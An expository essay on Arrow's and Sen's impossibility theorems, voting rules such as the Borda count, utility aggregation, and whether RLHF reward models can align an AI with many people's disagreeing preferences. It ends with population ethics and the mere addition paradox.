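- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y. If voters change their minds only about z, the order of x and y stays the same.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Authors often leave some of these conditions out of the list, even though the proof needs them. Arrow built the social ordering into his definition of a social welfare function, and many statements of the theorem mention the finite number of voters only in passing.

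### How the proof works

A group of voters is decisive if, for any options x and y, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the other voters think. One standard proof starts with a decisive group and shrinks it until only one person is left.

1. All the voters together are decisive, by the Pareto condition.
2. A group that gets its way on one pair of options, against the opposition of everyone else, is decisive on every pair. Suppose a group gets A above B in this way. Let its members rank A, B, C, and let everyone else put B first. The collective ranking has A above B, because the group gets its way, and B above C, because everyone agrees. By transitivity, A is above C. The other voters could have ranked A and C either way, so by independence the group always gets A above C. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.
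3. A decisive group of two or more voters contains a smaller decisive group. In the example, suppose the 75 voters who prefer B to C are decisive, so B is above C. If B is also above A, the 45 have got their way alone, because everyone else prefers A to B. Otherwise A is at least as good as B and therefore above C, so the 30 have got their way alone, because everyone else prefers C to A. By step 2, either the 45 or the 30 are decisive.
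4. Repeating step 3 shrinks the group further. With finitely many voters it eventually comes down to one person, who is a dictator.

Other proofs find the dictator more directly. The University of Pennsylvania's *Notes on Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* work through one by John Geanakoplos, using six voters and five options. The proof moves one option from the bottom to the top of the ballots, one voter at a time, and shows that the voter whose change moves that option in the collective ranking is a dictator.

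### What each way out costs

Simple examples show that three of the conditions are needed. With only two options, majority voting among two or more people meets all the other conditions, because a cycle needs at least three options. A rule that always ranks the options alphabetically violates only the Pareto condition, and one that copies the first voter's ranking violates only the ban on dictators.

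The first rule is useful when a choice really has only two options. But if someone has cut a longer list down to two, that person may have more influence than the voters. The other two rules are useless to anyone who wants to take people's preferences into account.

However, a dictator in Arrow's sense need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting closest. He is therefore always in the majority, which makes him a dictator under majority voting. This can happen because Zelig never disagrees with both other members. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator wins even when everyone else disagrees.

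**An infinite electorate.** *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics* states a theorem by Peter Fishburn that some rule meets all the other conditions if there are infinitely many voters. Julian Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published a proof. The rule sorts groups of voters into "large" and "small" ones:

- Of any group and the group of everyone else, exactly one is large.
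- The voters whom two large groups have in common also form a large group.
- Any group that contains a large group is large.
- Every finite group is small.

The collective ranking puts x at least as high as y if the voters who rank x at least as high as y form a large group. Transitivity follows from the second and third conditions, and the last condition ensures that no single voter is a dictator. Step 4 of the proof of Arrow's theorem fails here because a decisive group can keep shrinking forever without being reduced to one voter.

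The usual proof shows that such a sorting exists but doesn't construct one. The rule also treats voters unequally. If we number the voters, either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered ones count as a large group and can outvote the others, although neither group is bigger in the ordinary sense. The theorem does need the premise that there are finitely many voters, but every real electorate meets it, so this example offers no practical way around the theorem.

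Majority voting works well if voters' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options lie along a line, such as from left to right, and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle when an odd number of voters have such preferences, and that the median voter's favourite wins.

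With three options, the middle one on the line can't be anyone's last choice. In the example, each option is the last choice of some voters, so no arrangement along a line works. If the 25 voters who ranked C, A, B had ranked C, B, A instead, B would be nobody's last choice and would beat A by 70 to 30 and C by 75 to 25.

The number of voters has to be odd because ties can make the group's ranking intransitive. If one voter ranks C, A, B and another ranks B, C, A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. Adding an imaginary voter whose ranking never changes solves the problem.

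The drawback is that someone must know in advance that people's preferences fit this pattern. The pattern is plausible when people are choosing the size of a budget, but much less so when they are choosing between policies that differ in several ways at once. Milder restrictions don't help much, because typical proofs only need every combination of rankings to be possible for some set of three options.

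**Cycles.** Majority voting meets all the conditions except the one that the collective ranking must be transitive. Without transitivity, the order of the votes can decide the result, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner. In the example, if A faces B first and the winner faces C, then C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if C faces A first, B wins.

Arrow's transitivity condition can be weakened to cover only strict preferences, not ties. Amartya Sen found a rule that meets this weaker condition and Arrow's other conditions, but Allan Gibbard showed that all such rules give power to an oligarchy. The oligarchs get their way whenever they agree, and each can veto any strict preference that goes against their own. If the oligarchy includes everyone, nearly every contested question ends in a tie.

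In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) accept cycles but avoid picking an arbitrary winner by allowing mixtures of options, such as lotteries. One lottery is collectively preferred to another if, when an option is drawn from each, a random voter is more likely to prefer the option from the first. In the example, no lottery beats one that picks A with probability 50%, B with 40% and C with 10%. Against A, for instance, it wins by 40 points when it draws C and loses by 10 when it draws B, so its average margin is 0.1 × 40 − 0.4 × 10 = 0.

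Leaving a serious decision to chance may be hard to accept, though a mixture can also mean dividing money or time among the options. The method also assumes that voters care only about which lottery is more likely to give them the better option, not how much better it is.

### The Borda count and what counts as irrelevant

The Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it. In the example, each voter's first choice gets two points and their second choice gets one:

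- A gets 30 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 85 points.
- B gets 30 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 120 points.
- C gets 45 × 1 + 25 × 2 = 95 points.

The collective ranking is therefore B, C, A. It is always complete and transitive, because the rule orders options by a number.

Now suppose the 45 voters who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C. Nobody has changed the order in which they rank A and B, but A now has 130 points, B has 120 and C has 50. A has overtaken B, which violates independence. Voters can also use this to manipulate the count. If the 45 really rank B, A, C, they can make B win by claiming to rank B, C, A.

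Removing C from the ballot is a slightly different case. If the voters then rank only A and B, A wins by 55 to 45. If officials keep the original scores, B still leads by 120 to 85. Brandl and Brandt, drawing on Sen, call these methods the narrow and the broad Borda rule, respectively. The broad rule lets preferences about an unavailable option affect the result. The narrow rule avoids this, but the order of A and B changes when C is removed.

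Arrow's own version of independence requires the choice from a menu to depend only on preferences among the options on that menu. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that Arrow also tacitly assumed menu independence, meaning that one collective ranking governs the choice from every menu. With his version of independence, the theorem needs this premise, because the narrow Borda rule satisfies all the other conditions without it. With the pairwise version in the list above, Sen showed that the impossibility follows even without menu independence.

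One reason to require independence is that it prevents one candidate from spoiling an election for another by taking some of their votes. Another is Arrow's argument that we can't observe preferences about options that aren't available. But "irrelevant" is a loaded word. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would have made preferences about Ralph Nader irrelevant to the ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore, even though Nader was on the ballot.

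Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that the condition is stronger than it needs to be to prevent spoilers, and that it stops a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. Maskin's weaker condition allows the collective ranking of two options to depend also on how many other options each voter places between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with several others that most voting rules satisfy. In the example, the 45 voters first ranked C between B and A and then ranked nothing between them, so the weaker condition allows the collective ranking of A and B to change.

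But the number of options in between is a crude measure of how strongly voters feel, because it depends on what else is on the ballot. If someone adds a near copy of C, which every voter ranks just below C, B's lead over A grows from 35 points to 80, even though nobody feels any more strongly about A and B than before.

### Rankings leave out strength of preference

Arrow's framework also assumes that the voting rule uses only rankings. Thirty voters who rank A first, B second and C third might think B nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. Voters could instead report how good each option is for them on a common scale from 0 to 10. The table gives two sets of scores that fit the same rankings.

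| Voters | First case: A, B, C | Second case: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10, 9, 0 | 10, 1, 0 |
| 45 | 0, 10, 1 | 0, 10, 9 |
| 25 | 9, 0, 10 | 9, 0, 10 |
| Total | 525, 720, 295 | 525, 480, 655 |

B has the highest total in the first case and C in the second. A rule that uses only rankings can't distinguish the two cases. A rule that adds up the numbers always produces a complete and transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator. It also satisfies independence, restated to allow for numbers, because the order of A and B depends only on the numbers for A and B. Summing utilities therefore shows that Arrow's theorem needs the premise that the rule uses only rankings.

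This works only if the numbers mean the same thing for different people. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Sen proved in 1970 that without such comparisons between people, measuring each person's utility more finely doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem. If a voter gives A 10 and B 9, for example, multiplying both numbers by 9 and subtracting 80 leaves A at 10 but moves B to 1. If each person's scale is arbitrary, the rule must give the same result for both sets of numbers. Independence also requires the rule to compare A with B using only information about those two options, so all it can use from this voter is the preference for A over B, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

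A more modest way to add information is to have voters grade each option as "good", "acceptable" or "poor". A rule can then rank options by their median grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, with an odd number of voters this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But voters have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their standards may differ widely, grades provide no more usable information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

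### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 John Harsanyi used people's preferences about risk to argue for adding up utilities. Suppose a voter finds B exactly as good as a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. If we set A at 10 and C at 0 for this voter, B must be 9. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet certain consistency conditions has such a scale. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

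Harsanyi assumed that each individual has preferences of this kind, that society's preferences meet the same conditions, and that society agrees with everyone whenever they all agree. The theorem is that society's utility for an option x must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is the utility of x for person i, and wᵢ is that person's weight.

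This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi considered one profile at a time. He had no independence condition linking the results for different profiles, so the weights can change when people's preferences do. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights, which can change the winner. In the first case in the table, multiplying the 25 voters' numbers by five leaves their preferences among lotteries unchanged, but the totals become 1,425 for A, 720 for B and 1,295 for C, so A wins instead of B.

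A common way to fix the weights is to give each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. The result can then depend on which options are included. In the first case, B beats A by 72 to 52.5 if we include all three. If C is no longer available and we reset the scales for A and B alone, A wins by 55 to 45, as under the narrow Borda rule.

Peitler and Schlag show that both versions follow from weakening one of Arrow's conditions while strengthening some of the others. We have to set each scale by the options on the menu if we weaken menu independence, or by all the options possible in the setting, available or not, if we weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives. They defend the first approach with an example from Sen, in which a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two.

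For the second approach, they use an example from Pearce about five children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth lives. Four of the five children prefer the first option. Scales based on only these two options would also favour it, by 4 to 1, because each child's preference would count equally. If the scales also cover options in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing and the second option wins. This is a strong argument for considering unavailable options as well, but someone then has to decide which ones to include, and that decision can change the result.

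### Cardinal preferences and extrapolated volition

These questions came up in discussions of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have a powerful AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lukeprog (2011) suggested that neuroscience offered a way around Arrow's theorem, because the brain seems to encode preferences as quantities rather than just rankings, with a natural unit of nerve impulses per second.

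Even if that is right about the brain, Sen showed that quantities are not enough unless we can compare them between people. Wei Dai replied to lukeprog that it seems morally indefensible to combine people's preferences on whatever scale their brains happen to use. Another commenter asked what would happen if someone rewired themselves to multiply all their utilities by 100. That person's own choices would stay the same, but they would have far more influence on the collective choice. lukeprog answered that combining people's utilities was a separate problem, beyond the scope of the post.

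*Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (Schmeidler and Kalai, 1977) extends Arrow's impossibility theorem to von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences. Each person submits a family of equivalent utility scales, and the rule must return such a family for society. The paper's independence condition requires society's preferences over a subset of the options to depend only on individual preferences over that subset. Brandl and Brandt add that the theorem needs at least four options.

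It is less clear whether the theorem needs continuity, the condition that small changes in individual preferences never make society's preferences jump. According to the 1977 abstract, the impossibility holds with continuity and fails without it. But Brandl and Brandt report that Hylland (1980) pointed out in a comment on the paper that continuity is not required.

In 2013 another LessWrong post used this theorem to argue that extrapolated volition could avoid Arrow's impossibility result only by modelling human preferences without a continuity axiom. The argument confuses two conditions. The continuity axiom in utility theory is about how one person compares lotteries, while the condition in the theorem is about how society's preferences respond to changes in individual ones. If Hylland was right, dropping the theorem's condition wouldn't help either.

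Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had proposed extrapolated volition, asked in the comments what would go wrong if we added up everyone's utility functions. Another commenter answered that summing normalised utilities violates the independence condition. The table shows this if we read its numbers as utilities on a scale from each person's worst option to their best. Each voter's preference between A and B is the same in both cases, and therefore so are their preferences among lotteries over just those two. But B has the higher sum in the first case and A has the higher sum in the second, because the 30 voters' views about C changed where B falls on their scale.

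Yudkowsky himself suggested adding the utility functions without normalising them, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem assumes that the units of a person's scale have no meaning, whereas an unnormalised sum treats them as meaningful and comparable between people. The sum satisfies independence, but it is vulnerable to a utility monster, someone whose numbers are so large that they outweigh everyone else's. Normalising prevents this by giving every scale the same length, but then a person who barely cares about any of the options counts as much as one whose life depends on them.

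## Do voting theorems show that an AI cannot be aligned with many people?

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people often disagree. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) uses Arrow's theorem and a related theorem by Amartya Sen to argue that no democratic version of this training can align an AI with all of its users.

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe its main steps:

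1. People known as raters compare two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a number, so that the answers raters prefer tend to get higher numbers.
3. The developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards.

The second step combines many people's choices into a single scale, so it works like a voting rule even if no one designed it as one.

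### Three gaps in the argument from Arrow's theorem

Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is "no unique voting rule" for training an AI while treating all raters equally. But the theorem shows that no rule at all meets Arrow's conditions. "No unique rule" suggests that several rules would work and that nothing singles out one of them. Mishra's advice that companies disclose their voting rules or agree on a common one fits this weaker reading.

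Different voting rules can rank options differently given the same votes, and we can see this without Arrow's theorem. In an example with 23 voters from Conitzer and colleagues, the Borda count ranks three options C, B, A; a second common rule ranks them A, B, C; and a third ranks them B, C, A. All three rules violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that a rule based on rankings has to give up some independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

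The second gap is that Mishra's list of Arrow's conditions leaves out unrestricted domain, the requirement that a voting rule work for every possible combination of individual rankings. Mishra may have meant to include it in the definition of a voting rule, but the condition matters because it may not hold for some questions put to raters. For example, if raters differ only over how long an answer should be, their preferences may be single-peaked, and majority voting then gives a consistent ranking.

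Mishra's list also omits the requirement that the collective ranking be complete. Without it, a rule that ranks one answer above another only when every rater agrees meets all four of Mishra's conditions. Such a rule would be of little use in training, though, because it would leave every disputed pair unranked.

The third gap is that Arrow's theorem assumes the rule can use only rankings, whereas each rater in Mishra's model has a numerical reward function and prefers whichever conversation has the higher total. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explicitly states the rankings-only premise, and also the premise that welfare comparisons between people are unavailable. If the raters' numbers were on a common scale, developers could avoid the theorem by adding them up.

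Most RLHF data records only which answer raters prefer, so Mishra could reply that developers never see how strong those preferences are. But that obstacle comes partly from the question developers ask. They could ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, though they would still need a common scale to compare one rater's preferences with another's.

### Sen's paradox

Sen's theorem is about rights. Suppose each person should have the final say on some private matter, such as the colour of their own walls. Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

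- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule makes a choice whatever people's preferences are.
- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, the rule doesn't choose y when x is available.
- **Minimal liberalism:** at least two people each have the final say over some pair of options.

The theorem doesn't need independence, and it doesn't need a transitive collective ranking.

Sen's example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, and would rather read it than let it go to waste. If we number the options 1 for "Prude reads it", 2 for "Lewd reads it" and 3 for "nobody reads it", their rankings are:

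- Prude: 3, 1, 2
- Lewd: 1, 2, 3

Prude decides whether Prude reads the book, so 3 beats 1. Lewd decides whether Lewd reads it, so 2 beats 3. Both prefer 1 to 2, so 1 beats 2 by the Pareto condition. Each option therefore loses to another, so the rule cannot choose any of them.

Mishra adapts this to an AI that could say a political party is fascist (output 1), say it is not (output 2), or say the matter is complicated (output 3). Rater A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences means ranking 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, which leads to an inconsistency.

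The order 2, 3, 1 is consistent with both of these judgements. It is also consistent with the only preference the raters share, 3 over 1, so the AI can choose output 2 without violating any of Sen's conditions.

The example would produce a contradiction only if B's ranking were 1, 2, 3, like Lewd's. That change would also require a new story, because Mishra describes B as someone who feels strongly that the party is not fascist, and such a person would hardly want the AI to say that it is.

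The mistake doesn't affect Sen's theorem, but the theorem is too weak to support Mishra's conclusion that any AI trained with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". Sen's theorem is that for every rule there are *some* preferences that lead to a conflict. It doesn't follow that actual users have such preferences. If all users wanted the same thing, for example, there would be no conflict.

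The condition about rights, Sen's notion of liberalism, also suits only some decisions. According to *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), it is sensible for personal matters such as wallpaper, but applying it to state surveillance would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over some aspect of the surveillance. What a chatbot tells millions of people about a political party is more like surveillance than wallpaper, so it's unclear why one rater should have the final say over it.

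### RLHF as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard reward models in RLHF use a voting rule called Borda count to rank answers. An answer's Borda count here is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

The usual reward model predicts that people will prefer answer a to answer b with probability

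P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r(a) and r(b) are the rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof:

1. When the model fits the data as well as it can, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Otherwise, raising or lowering that answer's reward would improve the fit.
2. The higher an answer's reward, the higher its predicted win rate.
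3. So the answers with higher actual win rates get higher rewards.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

We can apply this to the earlier example of 100 voters by treating A, B and C as answers. B wins 60% of its comparisons, C wins 47.5% and A wins 42.5%, so the reward model ranks them B, C, A. The best-fitting rewards predict that A beats B about 38% of the time, although 55% of the voters prefer A. The three majorities form a cycle, so no set of rewards can match them all.

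So Arrow's theorem does not rule out RLHF in this idealised form, because RLHF violates independence. That can be a serious flaw, since the "irrelevant" alternatives are whatever other answers happened to be in the data. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins, although a majority put blue first. Without green, blue would win by three to two.

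Near-copies are a particular problem because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, so that adding another paraphrase has little effect, though someone still has to decide how to measure resemblance.

The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students with low incomes. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This helps the majority slightly but could greatly harm students who need the money.

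Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons between answers, no algorithm can always rank the answers by their average value to people if it doesn't know what lies behind each choice. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. The comparisons would look the same whether the 60% cared a little and the 40% a lot, or the other way round.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under the Borda count.

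The "voters" can also be criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had judged answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

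They also trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. When they scored answers by the low end of this range, the model rated the harmful answer higher in only 13.4% of cases. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%. So a developer can learn something about disagreement among raters from the data without knowing which standard each rater used.

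Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they train the reward model. This changes the voting rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. In the example of 100 voters, each answer beats one other, so all three tie.

### Overruling everyone

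The Borda count at least respects unanimity, but real reward models may not. They have to score answers that no rater has seen, so they can't set each answer's score separately. Instead, they usually turn each answer into a list of numbers, called features, and calculate the reward from those.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that every method in a broad class of standard ways to fit the weights, including the usual one, violates both the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency. Violating the Pareto condition means that the fitted model can rank one answer above another even when all raters prefer the second. Pairwise majority consistency requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if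 some choice of weights produces it.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen with an example that needs only one rater. The example has two features, and the squares of the two weights must add up to 1. The answers are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0) and C = (−0.01, 0.01). If the rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, A is worth 0.5, C is worth 0.005 and B is worth 0, so the rater prefers C to B.

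The fitting method favors confident predictions as well as correct ones. It therefore puts almost all the weight on the first feature, which clearly separates A from the other two answers. C then gets a reward of about −0.01 and ranks below B, even though the only rater prefers C to B. With several raters, this kind of misranking can occur without a preset limit on the weights, because disagreement between raters can have a similar effect.

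More complex reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the Pareto condition can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on their parameters. This matters less when the voters are thousands of raters, because they will rarely all agree. But developers also train models on short lists of written principles, and it would be strange for an answer that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another to get a lower reward.

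These results apply to particular ways of fitting a reward model, and other ways do better. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions. It considers only rankings that some choice of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it puts first the answer that wins the most majority contests, then chooses each later answer in the same way. The rule has to check unanimous preferences separately because, as Ge and colleagues also prove, no rule for such models can meet the Pareto condition if it uses only the majority preference on each pair.

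Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the standard fitting method and change the data. Under some further assumptions, the Pareto condition holds for weighted sums of features if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions and the differences between answers are equally large, but majority consistency can still fail. A more practical algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) still violates both conditions, though less often than the standard method.

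### How much do people lose?

Arrow's theorem doesn't measure how bad it is to break one of its conditions. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss in average utility. Each user gives each answer a utility between 0 and 1. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any chatbot could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2 means that users could get only half the average utility that was possible.

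They assume that people choose more reliably when the difference matters more to them. A user prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is the user's utility and β measures how reliable people's choices are. If each user makes only one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

When β is 1, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 73% of the time, and the minimum distortion is about 1.08. When β is 5, they choose the better answer 99.3% of the time, and the minimum distortion is about 2.5.

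More reliable choices make things worse because they reveal less about how strongly people prefer an answer. People often choose the answer they like less when their preference is slight, but rarely when it is strong, so the win rates partly reflect how much they care. If everybody always chose the answer they liked better, a slight preference would look exactly like a strong one.

For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, or twice the minimum, even with no limit on how far the chatbot can move from the original model. Developers usually keep the chatbot close to the original, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Depending on how developers choose the pairs to compare, it can even be unbounded for a fixed β. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller.

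Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum of about β/2, with or without the restriction. It looks for a chatbot whose answers people would prefer to any rival's at least half the time, instead of giving answers a reward. For a single prompt, the result is a maximal lottery, the kind of lottery Brandl and Brandt used to deal with voting cycles. In the example with colours, the chatbot would always answer blue.

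Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries because they respect majorities and satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to lotteries. But respect for majorities doesn't help the students who need Pell Grants. If there are only two possible answers and 80% of users always choose the one that leaves the grants out, a maximal lottery leaves them out every time.

Better data could help more than a better voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons from each rater, but not one, are enough to work out how different types of preference are distributed in the population. Developers could then aim for the highest average utility, or give more weight to people who would otherwise do badly. The time raters take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

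### Samples and summaries

Developers also can't ask everyone about everything. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies rules that use only a random sample of people's views on a random sample of issues. If each issue has at least three possible outcomes and any combination of rankings is permitted, no such rule can satisfy a convergence condition together with versions of the Pareto and independence conditions adapted to samples. The paper also shows that a stronger version of the impossibility holds exactly when the permitted combinations have a certain cyclic structure.

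Alignment with many people is more achievable when each issue has only two outcomes. Given a large enough sample, a form of majority voting then comes close to the highest possible level of agreement with the whole population. An AI that can give a wider range of answers needs a larger sample, because it can fit the sample without fitting the population. Qiu counts the comparisons used in RLHF as two-outcome issues. Agreement means the share of people who side with the AI, so it doesn't measure how much they care.

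Reward models work with summaries of answers as well as samples of people. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show that a reward model's avoidable error is the sum of two parts:

avoidable error = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish between answers. The agreement cost arises because no set of rewards fits people's combined preferences. Suppose two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. If the features don't distinguish answer 1 from answer 3, the model has to predict an even split between them, even though two thirds of people prefer 3. If the features distinguish all three, matching these preferences requires each answer's reward to exceed the next one's by log 2, with answer 1 following answer 3. The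 three differences would add up to 3 log 2, but they always add up to zero because each reward is added once and subtracted once.

More detailed features reduce the first kind of error but can increase the second. In experiments with artificial data and with real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at a medium level of detail. They describe this as turning the impossibility into a tradeoff, which is fair as a description of how well a reward model fits its data. But using less detailed features only leaves disagreements between people out of the reward model, without resolving them.

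### Does everyone need the same answer?

Arrow's theorem is about producing one collective ranking, and an AI may not need one. Ten people who disagree about how formal a chatbot should be can each choose their own setting instead of voting. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to serve people with different preferences: developers can train separate reward models for different groups, adapt one model to each user, or have a model present several views side by side. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes approaches in which different stakeholders set their own targets and nobody has to combine them.

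Mishra reaches a similar conclusion and recommends AI systems that are "narrowly aligned" with particular groups. So the claim that universal alignment is impossible is about a single system that behaves the same way towards everyone. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also mentions a separate argument by Henselmans and colleagues that a single system cannot be fairly aligned with several stakeholders.

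Personal settings favour rights over the Pareto condition, but they don't remove Sen's paradox. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have an AI assistant that could read the book aloud to them. If each controls their own assistant, Lewd hears the book and Prude doesn't. Both would have preferred Prude to hear it instead of Lewd, so this outcome violates the Pareto condition. Few people would object, because those preferences are largely about interfering with somebody else.

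Another approach sets limits first and combines preferences only within them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. It tests them on people's preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, chatbot answers and trolley problems. A limit on harm could protect the students who need Pell Grants, whose interests a majority vote would ignore. These methods need more information than rankings provide, because they assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

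Defenders of the impossibility claim can reasonably reply that many decisions can't be personal. One kidney can go to only one patient. A user who wants help writing a fraudulent email may be happy with an AI that provides it, but the person who receives the email will not be. Somebody has to decide what an AI should refuse to do for anyone, and how much harm to others is too much. Even the extent of personalisation is a shared decision, because an AI that always agrees with its user may reinforce the user's views and affect everyone else.

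Asking for a single winner instead of a full ranking does not help much either. Conitzer and colleagues note that a theorem similar to Arrow's holds for rules that choose one option, or a set of acceptable ones. Shared decisions need some rule, and any rule based only on rankings will therefore have at least one of the faults these theorems describe.

The voting theorems apply equally to parliaments, juries and hospital committees, but people don't usually conclude that such bodies can't make acceptable decisions. If alignment with many people means giving each of them what they want, it is impossible whenever two people want the same kidney, and we don't need Arrow's or Sen's theorem to show that. If it means using a fair procedure, the theorems limit which procedures are available, but people still have to decide which faults they can accept.

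The formula that developers use to train a model can act as a voting rule without anyone having examined it as one (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*). Mishra's proposal that companies publish their voting rules would help people examine these rules, and it is a good idea whether or not universal alignment is impossible.

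## Can human values be specified if our principles conflict?

The voting theorems are about disagreements between people, but one person's principles can conflict too. Some of the clearest cases come from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses these cases to argue that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function, a formula that ranks every possible outcome.

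### The mere addition paradox

Let welfare measure how good a life is for the person who lives it, with any number above zero standing for a life worth living. Compare three populations:

- A has 10 people at welfare 100.
- A+ has the same 10 people at 100, and 10 more people at 50.
- B has 20 people at 80.

A+ seems no worse than A, since nobody loses anything and ten extra people have good lives. B seems better than A+, because its total welfare is 1,600 instead of 1,500, its average is 80 instead of 75, and everyone is equally well off. Therefore, if we can compare any two populations and "better than" is transitive, B is better than A.

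We can repeat the two steps, starting from B. Each round doubles the number of people and lowers their welfare by a fifth. After 20 rounds there are about 10.5 million people, each with a welfare of about 1.15, and the argument implies that this is better than ten excellent lives. Derek Parfit, who devised the paradox, called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2013), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, writes that most philosophers seem to agree with Parfit that it is unacceptable, but that theories which avoid it tend to have other implications that are hard to believe.

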